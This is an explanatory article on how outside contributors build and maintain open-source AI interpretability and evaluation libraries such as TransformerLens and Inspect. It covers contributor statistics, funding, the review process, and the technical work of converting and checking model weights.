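# Community contributions to open-source interpretability and evaluation software

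## What is this software, and who builds it?

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, copy and change. AI safety researchers rely on a small number of open-source libraries for interpretability, which means examining what happens inside a language model while it runs, and for evaluation, which means measuring what a model can do or tends to do. TransformerLens is an interpretability library. Inspect is an evaluation framework, and Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-made evaluations that run in it. All three have grown partly through code from people outside the teams that run them, although Inspect Evals sharply restricted outside contributions in 2026. These contributors include students, engineers with jobs elsewhere, people living on small grants, and employees of organisations that use the software.

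### Looking inside a model

A language model is a stack of layers. Text goes in as tokens (words or pieces of words), each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, and the last layer produces a score for every token that could come next. The numbers in between are the model's activations. Ordinary software for running models discards them, because someone who only wants the text doesn't need them. An interpretability library loads a model, records its activations, and lets the researcher change some of them during a run to see how the output changes.

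Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after he left the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic and tried to do independent research. On the project's front page, he recalls that there were plenty of good tools for using and training models but very few for studying how they work internally. He based much of the design on Garcon, a tool Anthropic had built for its own researchers. In a minimal session, one command loads GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that fits on a laptop, and a second runs it on "Hello World" and returns the next-token scores and a copy of the activations. Users can also attach functions that edit, remove or replace any activation as the model computes it.

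By mid-2026, TransformerLens could load more than 9,000 models from over 50 architecture families, which are groups of models that share a layer design. Its maintainers, who have the right to accept changes, are Jonah Larson and Bryce Meyer. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) introduced himself to users as a software engineer with ten years in enterprise software who had become primary maintainer that February. Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, who endorsed a grant application on the TransformerLens funding page, wrote that over 500 public code repositories depend on the library, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research.

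Researchers mostly at Northeastern University, including David Bau, built the nnsight library. *NNsight and NDIF*, by Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, presents it as a way to study models too big for a researcher to run. The user writes ordinary Python inside a marked block, and the library carries out those instructions as the model reaches each layer. The opening example in the nnsight documentation gives GPT-2 the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", sets the first layer's output to zero, and saves a later layer's activations and the final scores. Comparing those scores with those from an unmodified run gives some evidence of what the first layer contributes. The same code can run on a laptop or, with one extra setting, on NDIF, a remote service that hosts larger models.

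SAELens has the narrower purpose of training and analysing sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that re-express a model's activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero at any moment, in the hope that people can interpret individual features. Decode Research hosts the code, and the SAELens front page lists Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin as maintainers. The library is closely tied to TransformerLens, but its documentation also covers using it with nnsight or any other source of activations. The projects therefore share users, and a researcher who knows one can contribute to another without starting from scratch.

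### Testing a model

An evaluation framework provides shared code for calling models, retrying failed requests and storing results, so developers don't have to rewrite it for each new test. The documentation for *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, divides an evaluation into three parts. The dataset holds the questions or tasks as samples, each usually an input and a target answer. The solver produces the model's response, either through a single call or through an agent that uses tools over many turns. The scorer grades the response. If a model will run its own code, a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) keeps that code away from the rest of the machine. Every run also writes a log that a person can read sample by sample.

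SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, takes about a dozen lines of code in Inspect. The dataset line specifies which columns hold the question and the answer, the solver sends each question to the model once, and the scorer uses a model to judge whether the free-text reply agrees with the target. A second example in the documentation is a capture-the-flag challenge, a computer security exercise in which the player must find a hidden string of text. Its solver is an agent with command-line access inside a sandbox and up to three attempts, and its scorer only checks whether the string appears in the agent's submission. Small choices matter in both evaluations. For instance, in one of Inspect's model-graded scorers, the model under test grades its own answers unless the user names a different grader.

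### Inspect is not Inspect Evals

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, created Inspect and released it as open source in May 2024. AISI and Meridian Labs develop it today. In November 2024, AISI, the London organisation Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute jointly launched Inspect Evals. They did so because, as Allaire wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals*, organisations had each been writing private versions of the same benchmarks, which duplicated work and left the results without peer review. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating frontier AI, now maintains Inspect Evals.

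Inspect and Inspect Evals are easy to confuse, and people often do. Their names differ by one word, and the code for both is under the same UK government account on GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code. Inspect's tutorial refers readers to Inspect Evals for full versions of its examples. The package page for Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* (2026) still lists "UK AI Security Institute" as the author, a few lines above the text that names Generality Labs as maintainer. Jay Bailey, the technical lead of Inspect Evals, had to explain the difference under a forum post by someone whose code he had just reviewed, and he conceded that the structure "is pretty confusing".

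Contributors need to know which team will read their work. Inspect Evals depends on Inspect, but the Inspect team is responsible for a fault in how sandboxes start, while Generality Labs is responsible for a wrong answer key in a benchmark. The two teams have different staff, different funding and, since 2026, different rules about whose code they accept. Art O'Cathain, an AISI engineer quoted in a funding proposal that Arcadia Impact wrote in autumn 2025, said that bug reports and feature requests from Inspect Evals users had helped guide the development of Inspect itself.

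### Why give up a framework of one's own?

Several organisations have written their own evaluation frameworks. Apollo Research, which evaluates frontier AI agents for safety, had one that fitted its needs and had run tens of thousands of samples through it. It dropped that framework after a three-month trial of Inspect. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives the arguments for and against the switch.

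Apollo's case for switching to Inspect rested mostly on the benefits of sharing a framework with other organisations. Every group that tests agents has to build secure sandboxes and run tasks at scale, and Apollo thought it wasteful for each to solve those problems separately. It had also found it painful to rewrite its evaluations for whatever framework a partner used. A common framework would let teams exchange evaluations without rewriting them, and perhaps exchange advice too. Apollo called Inspect a natural Schelling point, meaning an option that people choose because they expect everyone else to choose it too. By this argument, Inspect becomes more useful to each user as more organisations adopt it.

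Adopting Inspect also had four drawbacks for Apollo. Apollo would lose control over basic design; its own framework emphasized type safety (automatic checking that each piece of code receives the kind of data it expects), and Inspect did not. A general tool would add complexity that Apollo didn't need. New features would take longer to arrive because outside maintainers have their own priorities. Moving the existing evaluations might take weeks and would introduce new bugs.

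The trial did not remove these drawbacks. Apollo ran into various problems with Inspect, though it judged none to be a fundamental obstacle, and it expected the disagreement over design to last. It changed its mind about the other drawbacks largely because of how the Inspect team, led by JJ Allaire at AISI, responded to its requests. The team gave good answers to complex questions within minutes or hours and had many of the features Apollo asked for ready the next morning. Apollo also expected Inspect to gain features that Apollo would have needed months to build alone, and it trusted the team to maintain the software for at least a few years.

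That is good evidence of how one demanding user fared with one team over three months, but weaker evidence about shared frameworks in general. The fear of slow turnaround went away only while skilled people had time to answer, so the trial would have gone differently with a smaller or busier team. Apollo was partly betting on particular maintainers, as everyone who builds on these libraries does to some extent.

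Apollo was already discussing improvements to type safety and configuration with the Inspect team, and it expected to contribute features or tutorials on running agent evaluations at scale. An organisation that relies on someone else's software has a strong reason to contribute code to it, since otherwise it must live with faults or keep a private, modified copy.

### How a change gets in

If a user of TransformerLens finds that a function returns a wrong value, the first step is to search the project's issues, the public list of bugs, questions and requests, and to open a new one if nobody has reported the fault. Opening an issue takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to further work. Some users stop there, while others fix the problem themselves in a copy of the code, since they don't have permission to change the original.

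They then submit the fix as a pull request, a proposal to make specific changes to the project. Automated tests run on it before anyone reads it closely, and automatic checks also cover formatting. According to the TransformerLens contributing guide, people who add a feature should also write tests for it. Those tests should use very small models because they run on machines without graphics processors, where even GPT-2 is slow.

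Tests catch only what somebody thought to test for, so a person reviews the code next. According to GitHub, reviewers comment on particular lines and the contributor revises the proposal, sometimes over several rounds. Many projects enforce this step in software. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* describes common settings that disable the merge button until at least one other collaborator has approved and every required check has passed. Anyone can submit code, but only people with write access to the repository can receive a formal request to review it. The power to approve code therefore stays with a few people, and more contributors do not by themselves mean more reviewers.

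Merging puts the change into the project's shared code, but most users install numbered releases from a public package index, so they do not get the change until a maintainer prepares a new release. The wait can be long. Version 3.0 of TransformerLens, released in April 2026, included more than a year of design and development, much of it on a separate branch of the code. Larson explained that the first digit of the version number had to change because the release removed functions and settings that existing users might rely on. Additions alone would not have required it. A maintainer who accepts an outsider's new function therefore makes a small commitment to keep it working, at least until the next release that removes existing features.

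### Who pays the contributors?

The word "community" suggests volunteers. In these projects it covers at least four arrangements.

Some contributors are unpaid volunteers. Matt Fisher, a software engineer in Melbourne with 20 years of experience, began volunteering in July 2024 with the group at Arcadia Impact that went on to manage Inspect Evals. Others contribute alongside a job or a degree. Pranshu, an engineer at the software company Cloudera, supported Arcadia's proposal and wrote that the variety of the evaluations had attracted him.

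Others are individuals who work on a project with grant funding rather than as employees. On Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly, Meyer asked for $10,000 to spend two months on the redesign that became TransformerLens 3.0, and another $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. Nanda, who had suggested that he apply, paid for the two months and disclosed that he had created the library and that his own projects stood to benefit. Inspect Evals has also had grant-funded contributors. Arcadia listed Anthony Duong as having come to the project through Manifund, and the same name appears among the four maintainers of SAELens.

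While Arcadia ran Inspect Evals, contractors did much of the building and reviewing. AISI paid Arcadia under a contract that began in January 2025, and Arcadia paid engineers, most of them part-time. Fisher moved from volunteering to a contract that month and by the autumn was working 20 to 30 hours a week. Alexander Putilin worked four to eight hours a week while also contracting for Anthropic. Scott Simmons worked 15 to 20 hours a week on top of a senior engineering job at an Australian bank, and Tania Sadhani worked 10 to 15 during an honours degree.

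Staff hold salaried posts. Allaire, for example, led Inspect as a member of AISI's technical staff. An Apollo engineer who sends Inspect a fix is also paid a salary for the work, but is an outside contributor because Apollo uses Inspect and does not run it. How contributors are paid does not determine their position in a project. Fisher was the main senior engineer on Inspect Evals while on a part-time contract, with no permanent post.

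People also move between these arrangements, as Fisher did within six months. A project's public GitHub history records the account behind each change and the date, but not who paid for the work. Counting the contributors therefore doesn't show how many of them worked for free.

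## How many people contribute, and how much of the work do they do?

By September 2025, well over a hundred accounts had proposed changes to Inspect, but two people had opened most of the pull requests. The figures for TransformerLens are less complete but suggest a similar pattern.

### Who writes Inspect?

Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, lists 1,613 pull requests from 155 accounts on its *inspect-ai* page. Maintainers had merged 1,218 of them (76%) when the data was last synced on 5 September 2025, about 16 months after Inspect's public release. The page also shows how many pull requests each of the fifteen most active accounts opened, so the number from the other 140 can be calculated.

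| Who opened the pull requests | Accounts | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| JJ Allaire | 2 | 655 | 41% |
| The account "dragonstyle" | 1 | 345 | 21% |
| Other top-fifteen accounts with a government label in the name | 6 | 137 | 8% |
| Other top-fifteen accounts without one | 5 | 146 | 9% |
| Dependabot, a program that proposes updates to a project's dependencies | 1 | 33 | 2% |
| Everyone else | 140 | 297 | 18% |

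Allaire's two accounts, jjallaire and jjallaire-aisi, and dragonstyle together opened exactly 1,000 pull requests, 62% of the total. The 140 accounts outside the top fifteen opened about two each, and none opened more than 11. Figures like these help estimate a project's bus factor, the smallest number of people whose departure would leave nobody who knows most of the code.

The share of work from outside contributors is harder to determine, because an account name is weak evidence of who employs someone. Allaire opened most of his pull requests from his account with no government label, and other AISI staff may have done the same. If dragonstyle belongs to the core team and every other unlabelled account belongs to an outsider, then outsiders opened 443 pull requests, or 27%. The true share is probably lower, since some of those accounts likely belong to staff.

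Bug reports and feature requests are spread much more evenly than pull requests. Ecosyste.ms counted 496 issues from 192 accounts, and the three accounts that opened 62% of the pull requests opened only 11% of the issues. One user, JasonGross, opened 25 issues but was not among the fifteen most active authors of pull requests. Many people evidently know Inspect well enough to find problems but leave the fixes to the core team. Most users open neither issues nor pull requests. The package was downloaded about 1.9 million times in a month, and although that greatly overstates the number of users because automated systems constantly reinstall packages, users must still outnumber contributors many times over.

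The number of contributors has kept growing. Allaire put it at over 50 in November 2024, and UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* put it at more than 240 in June 2026. The September 2025 count of 155 accounts isn't strictly comparable, because Ecosyste.ms counts every account that opened a pull request, including Dependabot, people whose proposals maintainers turned down, and Allaire twice. AISI doesn't explain how it counts contributors. If it counts only people whose changes maintainers merged, as is common, the number has grown more since 2025 than the figures of 155 and 240 suggest.

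Activity seems to have grown faster than the number of people. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in a single sequence, and Inspect had about 2,100 in total in September 2025. The 31 October 2026 entry in UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) includes number 6,224, so the total roughly tripled in 14 months. That release listed 19 numbered changes and came out three days after the previous one. The 62% figure covers Inspect up to September 2025, and the changelog doesn't credit changes to individual accounts, so it doesn't show whether two people still open most of the pull requests.

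### TransformerLens has a similar pattern

Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / TransformerLensOrg / TransformerLens issue stats* undercounts the all-time pull requests to TransformerLens. It gives a total of 102, from 36 accounts, but also gives 102 for the past year alone, when the library was already several years old. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / bryce13950 issue stats* lists 270 pull requests to TransformerLens from Bryce Meyer's account alone, plus 19 from when the code was under Nanda's account.

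The 102 pull requests may still be a fair sample of about a year's work. Meyer opened 43 of them, or 42%, and the next most active account opened five. Another 19 came from people GitHub lists as having no connection to the project, most of them presumably newcomers.

TransformerLens' *Releases* page is better evidence because it credits each change to an account. Its notes for versions 2.9.0 to 2.15.1, a period that includes early 2025, list 43 pull requests from ten people. The account degenfabian opened 18 and Meyer opened 16, together 79% of the total. Eight people opened the other nine. Pull requests are more concentrated here than in Inspect, although the sample is small and covers only changes that reached a release.

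In April 2024, by contrast, the project merged around 30 pull requests from around 20 people, Meyer reports in *TransformerLens 2.0*. It was his first month as primary maintainer, and many of the pull requests had been waiting a long time for a reply. People had kept contributing despite the delays, and the project merged their work once somebody had time for it. A monthly count of contributors therefore depends partly on whether a maintainer is available, and a quiet period in the release notes needn't mean that outsiders have lost interest.

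The two projects also differ in who shares most of the work with the lead developer. In Inspect, it is someone who opened 345 pull requests, far more than a casual contributor would. In TransformerLens, it was a newcomer with the account name degenfabian, who first contributed in version 2.9.0 and opened slightly more pull requests than Meyer did over the releases up to 2.15.1. The account appears to belong to Fabian, the contributor Meyer was mentoring. If so, one mentored newcomer opened twice as many pull requests as the eight occasional contributors combined.

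### How many evaluations are in Inspect Evals?

The backers of Inspect Evals publish counts of evaluations rather than pull requests. At the launch in November 2024, Allaire described "dozens" of evaluations and said the project had merged evaluations from over a dozen users. Arcadia Impact, which ran the collection before Generality Labs, put the total at more than 90 in September 2025. An undated copy of the collection's list, on the site that Generality Labs now maintains, has 109 entries. That copy still includes an invitation to submit new evaluations, so it predates the 2026 restrictions.

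In June 2026, UK AISI described Inspect Evals as a collection of more than 200 evaluations, probably confusing it with a broader listing on the Inspect website. The front page of UK AISI's *inspect_ai* repository also gives a figure of over 200, but links to that broader listing. An older copy of the page from UK AISI gave a figure of over 100 and linked to Inspect Evals itself.

The broader listing, UK AISI's *Evals*, combines Inspect Evals with Inspect Harbor, a separate package that lets Inspect run tasks written for the Harbor framework. In the coding section, Harbor entries clearly outnumber those from Inspect Evals. Several benchmarks appear more than once. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults, has one entry from each package, and FeatureBench has four, for its full and reduced versions on two kinds of infrastructure. Much of the "200+" total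 is therefore not the work of Inspect Evals contributors.

The 109 entries vary too. Among them:

- PaperBench, in which agents try to replicate machine learning papers from scratch, carries a note that the work is still in progress.
- The entry for a situational awareness benchmark covers 5 of its 16 tasks.
- A test of whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions draws on 20 datasets but counts as one entry.
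- The entry for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, remains even though a copyright complaint led to the dataset's removal.

A longer list doesn't necessarily contain many more tests for dangerous behaviour. Of the 109 entries, 41 test knowledge and reasoning, with material such as school science questions and reading comprehension, while 15 cover safeguards, 10 cybersecurity and 6 scheming. General tests are still useful in safety work. According to Arcadia's proposal, researchers ran capability evaluations to check that they had set up a new model correctly and to make sense of unusual results during testing exercises. But the total gives little idea of how well the collection covers AI risk, because it counts a grade-school arithmetic test the same as a test of evading oversight.

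### How other collections recruited contributors

Three older collections of language model tests also relied on many contributors, recruited in different ways. They provide some basis for judging whether work on Inspect is unusually concentrated.

BIG-bench, which researchers at Google organised, had hundreds of authors. People submitted tasks through GitHub and fellow contributors reviewed them, so the reviewing didn't fall entirely on a small central team. Contributors' reward included academic credit, as they became co-authors of the paper that introduced the collection. Other people's software now includes parts of BIG-bench, so those parts don't depend on the original repository. The list that Generality Labs maintains includes an evaluation made from 23 of BIG-bench's harder tasks, and another that replaces each with a more difficult task testing a similar skill.

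OpenAI Evals, a framework with a public collection of tests, offered early access to a new model to encourage contributions. A copy of Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / openai / evals issue stats* made no later than November 2024 lists 273 pull requests from 165 accounts. Maintainers had merged 108 of them (40%), compared with 76% for Inspect. These numbers may be incomplete, since the same service badly undercounted TransformerLens.

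If the sampled pull requests are roughly representative, the acceptance rate rose over time. Maintainers merged 68 of 131 pull requests (52%) in the year before the copy, and 40 of the 142 older ones (28%). An offer of model access could have produced the low early rate, because it gives people a reason to submit something quickly whether or not they care about the collection. Slow reviewing could also explain it, since contributors who wait months for a reply often give up. The average time to close a pull request was about a month over the whole sample and six days in the latest year. The counts can't separate the two explanations. The project was still merging contributions at the time of the copy, although that is weak evidence of its condition in 2026.

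The nonprofit research group EleutherAI has run its lm-evaluation-harness since 2020. It invites newcomers through a list of good first issues, a project board and a chat server. The LM Evaluation Harness contributing guide says that anyone submitting a new task should run it on a publicly available model, share the results and compare them with published ones. First-time contributors must also sign a licence agreement. The guide suggests discussing new features in an issue before writing them, which reduces the risk of spending weeks on something the maintainers don't want.

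Ecosyste.ms counted 872 commits to the harness from 59 people, in a tally probably made no later than 2023. (A commit is a saved change, and one pull request may contain several.) The most active person made about 28% of the commits. An automated check in August 2025, five years after the project began, found 30 commits in the previous 90 days and gave the project full marks for maintenance. It also found evidence of approval for 22 of 30 recent changes, so the maintainers didn't put every change through a formal review.

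Work in these collections was spread more widely than in Inspect. The three most active accounts opened 15% of the OpenAI Evals pull requests in the sample, compared with 62% for Inspect. The top fifteen opened 38%, compared with 82%. The kind of software probably explains part of the difference. A test in a collection is largely self-contained, so a newcomer can write one without understanding the rest, and a badly written test does little harm to the others. Inspect is a framework, and a change to how it runs agents or writes logs can affect every evaluation that depends on it. Such changes are far easier for a few people who know the whole design than for many people who each know only part of it.

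This explanation suggests that a high concentration in Inspect isn't by itself a sign that the project treats outsiders badly. It seems to fit TransformerLens too. Before version 3.0, Larson explained, adding a model architecture took significant effort because it had to fit into a single implementation shared by all supported models. Such work favours people who already know the code. Inspect Evals, a collection built for Inspect, would be the natural test case, but a list of its evaluations doesn't show how many people wrote them or how evenly they shared the work.

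### What the counts miss

Pull requests vary widely in size. Of degenfabian's 18 pull requests, nine each removed einsum, a general function for multiplying arrays, from a different place in TransformerLens. These could have been combined into one. Splitting them up is good practice, because a reviewer can check a small change more easily, but it raises the author's count from one to nine. In the same series of releases, zazamrykh added support for LLaVA, a model that handles images as well as text, and changed the library's text generation function to allow it. That work counts as one pull request, as does each of Meyer's small repairs to the settings for automated tests.

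Counting pull requests could overstate or understate a maintainer's share of the work. Maintainers open many trivial pull requests to keep the tests running and the dependencies up to date, which inflates their share. But they also do redesigns that take months and may reach the main code in a few very large merges. Counting lines of code wouldn't solve the problem, since moving a file can add thousands of lines and a difficult bug fix can change only one.

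Counts of pull requests understate what maintainers do, even in projects where maintainers already top the ranking, because they leave out work such as reviewing code and talking to users. Celia Waggoner worked about 20 hours a week on Inspect Evals in autumn 2025 as its engineering manager. According to the proposal from the team that preceded Generality Labs, her duties included answering incoming messages, assigning work, reviewing code and giving feedback to engineers, none of which requires opening a pull request. Meyer spent part of his first month asking around a dozen TransformerLens users what they wanted from the library, and this work is not recorded in the code.

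The counts also mix volunteers' work with paid work. The Manifund application *1 month full time contributing software to inspect* seeks funding to port benchmarks, write reusable components and build tools for reading evaluation logs. The applicant's stated goals include improving Inspect and building career capital. On GitHub, the resulting pull requests would look the same as a volunteer's, as would those from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In UK AISI's announcement of its playbook, METR engineer Mischa Spiegelmock says that METR has built its own evaluation platform on Inspect and actively contributes to the Inspect code, so that it can run larger and more complex evaluations. Some of the 140 accounts that averaged two pull requests each may well belong to people who did the work on salary.

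The same person can contribute to several projects under different arrangements. *Fixing open issues in TransformerLens* (Duong, 2024) describes a first contribution to open source, made as a project for an AI safety course. The account anthonyduong9 opened five of the 102 pull requests in the partial TransformerLens sample, the second most of any account. By September 2025, Duong had also opened six pull requests to Inspect Evals as a grant-funded contributor. The same name is on the list of SAELens maintainers, but separate counts for TransformerLens and Inspect Evals would show only a minor contributor to each.

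## What does it take to add a model to an interpretability library?

Adding a model that TransformerLens can't yet load is one of the most common jobs outsiders take on. In February 2025, the hundred newest entries in Ecosyste.ms' *TransformerLensOrg/TransformerLens issues and pull requests* included two requests for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and a later pull request from the account israel-adewuyi to support them. Other accounts proposed support for Mistral-Nemo, OLMo and Llama 3.1. The amount of work such a pull request takes depends on how the library runs models, which changed in version 3.0.

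### The older design: rebuild the model

Most openly released models run in Transformers, a code library from Hugging Face, which also hosts the model files. Before version 3.0, TransformerLens took only the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from Hugging Face. It ran them through HookedTransformer, its own implementation of the transformer, the layered design used by nearly all language models.

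A contributor therefore had to copy the model's settings, such as the number of layers, into the library's own configuration format. They then had to write a conversion function that gave each block of weights the name and shape HookedTransformer required. Finally, they ran the original and rebuilt models on the same text and compared the results.

The weight conversion could be short. The file for Qwen2 has 41 statements, according to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/pretrained/weight_conversions/qwen2.py* (2025), a report on how much of the code the project's tests run. Many only rename things, and the conversion function also handles the older Qwen1.5.

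Adding a model was harder when it calculated something in a way that HookedTransformer didn't support, because the contributor had to add an option to code that every other model also used. In the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, Nanda called the resulting code "a bit of a mess" because of all the on/off flags for different model families. For Llama 3.1, one account proposed configurations for two sizes of the model, and another proposed the correct constant and a new scaling rule for how the model encodes word positions. A model with the wrong constant still loads and runs without any warning to the user.

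The difference shows in the February 2025 list, where the pull request for LLaVA, the image-and-text model, drew 12 comments, more than any other entry. The pull requests for Qwen2.5 and Mistral-Nemo drew none.

### Converting GPT-2's attention weights

GPT-2 Small represents each token as 768 numbers and has 12 attention heads in each of its 12 layers. An attention head moves information between tokens. It scores each token up to the current one by multiplying that token's key by the current token's query, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and averages the tokens' values using those weights. In GPT-2 Small, each query, key and value is 64 numbers long.

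GPT-2 stores the weights that produce all the queries, keys and values of a layer in a single matrix with 768 rows and 2,304 columns. HookedTransformer needs them separately for each head, so the conversion goes as follows:

1. Cut the columns into three blocks of 768 × 768. Columns 0 to 767 produce the queries, 768 to 1,535 the keys, and 1,536 to 2,303 the values.
2. Cut the columns of each block into 12 groups of 64, one per head. Head 5 gets columns 320 to 383 of each block, so its key weights come from columns 1,088 to 1,151 of the original matrix.
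3. Stack the 12 groups, which gives an array of 12 × 768 × 64 for the queries, another for the keys and a third for the values.
4. Do the same with the biases, the constants that the layer adds after multiplying. GPT-2 stores 2,304 of them in a row, which become three arrays of 12 × 64.

*Multi-head attention*, a tutorial from the AI software company Modular, makes the same three-way split on the layer's output. A fourth matrix, which combines the heads' results, has to be split by rows instead, giving it the shape 12 × 64 × 768.

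Modular's *Weight adaptation* explains that the entry ending in "attn.bias" in each GPT-2 layer holds the mask that stops tokens from attending to later ones, and that a conversion should skip it. Its name makes it easy to confuse with the bias in step 4.

### What does comparing outputs catch?

A wrong conversion often produces an array of the right shape. A 768 × 768 block and a 12 × 768 × 64 array both contain 589,824 numbers, so the code can reshape one directly into the other without an error. But a direct reshape fills head 0 with the first 64 rows of the block, which hold weights from all 12 heads, and every head in the layer then produces meaningless output.

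Comparing outputs exposes this because each layer feeds into the next, so the final next-token scores (the logits) depend on all of them. The contributor runs both models on the same tokens and looks at the largest difference between their logits. The logits won't match exactly, since computers round numbers and the order of operations affects the rounding. According to TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence*, the difference in the current code is typically below 0.00005 at ordinary 32-bit precision, and a difference of 0.0001 or more is suspicious.

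A difference of intermediate size can come from either rounding or a small bug. The maintainers recommend repeating the comparison at 64-bit precision, which shrinks a rounding difference by about eight orders of magnitude but leaves a difference caused by a bug about the same size.

The effect of a missed bias depends on which one the contributor missed:

- Without the query bias, the scores change by different amounts for different tokens, so the head attends to the wrong places.
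- Without the value bias, the head attends correctly but its output is off by the same amount at every position.
- Without the key bias, all the scores that one query produces shift by the same amount. The step that turns scores into proportions ignores a uniform shift, so GPT-2's logits come out right even though its keys are wrong.

The output test therefore misses errors in the key bias, at least for GPT-2. (The argument fails for many newer models, which rotate their keys according to position.) The test also misses changes in the order of the heads. If a contributor shuffles whole heads but applies the same shuffle to the queries, keys, values and output matrix, the logits still match, because the layer adds up the heads' contributions and their order doesn't affect the sum. Nanda's notebook identifies head 5 in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small as an induction head, which helps the model continue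 a sequence it has seen before. After a consistent shuffle, a researcher who looked up head 5 would be studying a different head.

Neither error matters to someone who only wants text from the model, but both matter in an interpretability library, because its users study the intermediate values. Contributors therefore also compare activations at successive points, which helps them locate faults. For example, if the queries, keys and values match but the attention output doesn't, the usual cause is a wrong head reshape or a wrong number of key heads. If the activations differ before the first layer, the contributor has probably forgotten that some models, such as Google's Gemma, scale their input.

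### Layer-norm folding

HookedTransformer also changed the weights on purpose. Before each attention layer, GPT-2 applies layer normalisation, or layer norm, to the 768 numbers for each token. It subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. The next layer multiplies the result by its own weights, so HookedTransformer merged the two multiplications in advance, a step called folding.

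Take a single number. Call the normalised value z, the layer norm's weight and bias w and b, and the next layer's weight and bias W and c. Then

(zw + b)W + c = z(wW) + (bW + c).

If z = 2, w = 3, b = 1, W = 5 and c = 0, the original model computes 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 and then 7 × 5 = 35. The folded model has a weight of 15 and a bias of 5, so it computes 2 × 15 + 5 = 35. The outputs match, but a researcher who reads the activation between the two steps gets 7 from the original model and 2 from the folded one.

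By default, HookedTransformer applied a related change called centring. Each layer adds its output to a running total for the token, called the residual stream. Every layer subtracts the mean from that total before using it, so the mean has no effect, and the library removed it from each layer's output. It also centred the final matrix, which shifts all the logits at a position equally and doesn't change the probabilities.

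Folding makes some effects easier to see. GPT-2 has no bias on its final scores, but its last layer norm has one, and folding turns that into a separate bias for each of the 50,257 tokens. Common tokens such as "the" get a large boost and rare ones a penalty. In Nanda's notebook, GPT-2 has to continue a sentence about John and Mary at a store by naming the person Mary gives milk to. The right next word is "John". The folded bias raises the score for "John" relative to "Mary" by about 1.3, which alone makes "John" 3.7 times as likely as "Mary". The total gap between the two scores on that prompt is 4.3, so someone who ignored the bias could attribute too much of the gap to the attention heads.

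The extra processing adds a second place where a conversion can go wrong. The debugging guide recommends switching it off and matching the original model's outputs first. If the outputs differ only after the processing is switched back on, the contributor enables folding and each kind of centring one at a time to find the cause.

### The newer design: wrap the model

According to Larson, requests for particular models kept piling up under the older design. Version 3.0 introduced TransformerBridge, which runs Hugging Face's implementation of a model and attaches the library's standard names and access points to it. It leaves the original weights unchanged unless the user asks for folding.

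The contributor now writes an architecture adapter, a Python class that describes the layout of one family of models. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* divides it into three parts: settings, such as the type of normalisation; a map from standard names to the model's own; and rules for reshaping weights. In GPT-2's adapter, the standard name "blocks" points to Hugging Face's "transformer.h", while in a Llama-style model it points to "model.layers". The arithmetic from GPT-2's attention matrix is still needed, but a ready-made rule now handles it, and other adapters can reuse that rule. For models that store queries, keys and values separately, one line of code generates all the reshaping rules.

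TransformerLens' *Contributing* describes adding a model as "mostly bookkeeping". Much of the work is reading. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide* tells contributors to read the model's source code, choose the most similar existing adapter and list every difference before writing any code, and it calls coding too early the biggest waste of time. Models that look alike can use different names for the same setting. Model families that share one set of keys among several query heads need an extra setting, and omitting it causes cryptic shape errors.

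Someone also has to write the model's underlying implementation. Hugging Face's *Legacy model contribution* notes that developers and researchers contribute many of the models in Transformers. Contributors to TransformerBridge therefore don't have to write the implementation themselves, because other people, some of them also outside contributors, have already written it.

To show what happens inside attention, the bridge still reconstructs part of the calculation for many models, and this code can be wrong even when Hugging Face's is right. For ERNIE 4.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, the reconstruction wrongly assumed Llama's way of rotating queries and keys. The parity check measured logit errors as large as 13.6, according to the TransformerLens commit log, and the fix added support for the kind of rotation ERNIE 4.5 uses.

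### How the library checks an adapter

A contributor writes two layers of tests. Quick unit tests check the adapter's structure without loading a model, and a parity test loads a small real model and compares its logits with Hugging Face's. The contributor then runs a benchmark tool, verify_models, which puts the wrapped and original models side by side. For ordinary text models it has four phases:

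| Phase | What it tests | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the calculation agrees with Hugging Face's | 100% |
| 2 | Whether the access points work and gradients flow through them | 75%, and logits and loss must match |
| 3 | Whether folding and centring preserve the results | 75%, and logits and loss must match |
| 4 | Whether the generated text is coherent | 50%, advisory only |

Gradients measure how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly, and loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Models that take images or sound have extra phases.

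The guide suggests testing up to five models, preferably with no more than 7 billion parameters each. At 32-bit precision, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model occupy 28 gigabytes, more than most laptops can hold in memory. Contributors may use a 16-bit format for a model that doesn't fit, but rounding alone can then produce differences approaching 0.01, which hides small bugs.

The scores also need interpretation. M2M100, a translation model, scored only 38.6% for text quality because the benchmark didn't specify a target language. Its output was identical to the unwrapped model's. Conversely, a model can pass overall with an adapter bug that the required tests don't catch, according to the contributing guide. One such bug is a wrong setting for whether the text should begin with a special start token. The correct setting can differ between models in the same family, and their published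 settings aren't always reliable.

The claimed number of supported models rose from about 200 in version 2, by Meyer's count on the TransformerLens funding page, to more than 9,000. A program searches Hugging Face for models whose declared architecture has an adapter and adds them to a registry, so nobody had to write code for each one. The Marian adapter, for instance, covers 154 translation models, and its commit message records a benchmark run on one of them. Because the models share a layout, that run is reasonable evidence that the adapter works for the rest, but it doesn't test their individual settings. Several large models are in the registry with a note that somebody still needs to check them on bigger hardware.

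### Are there still adapters for newcomers to write?

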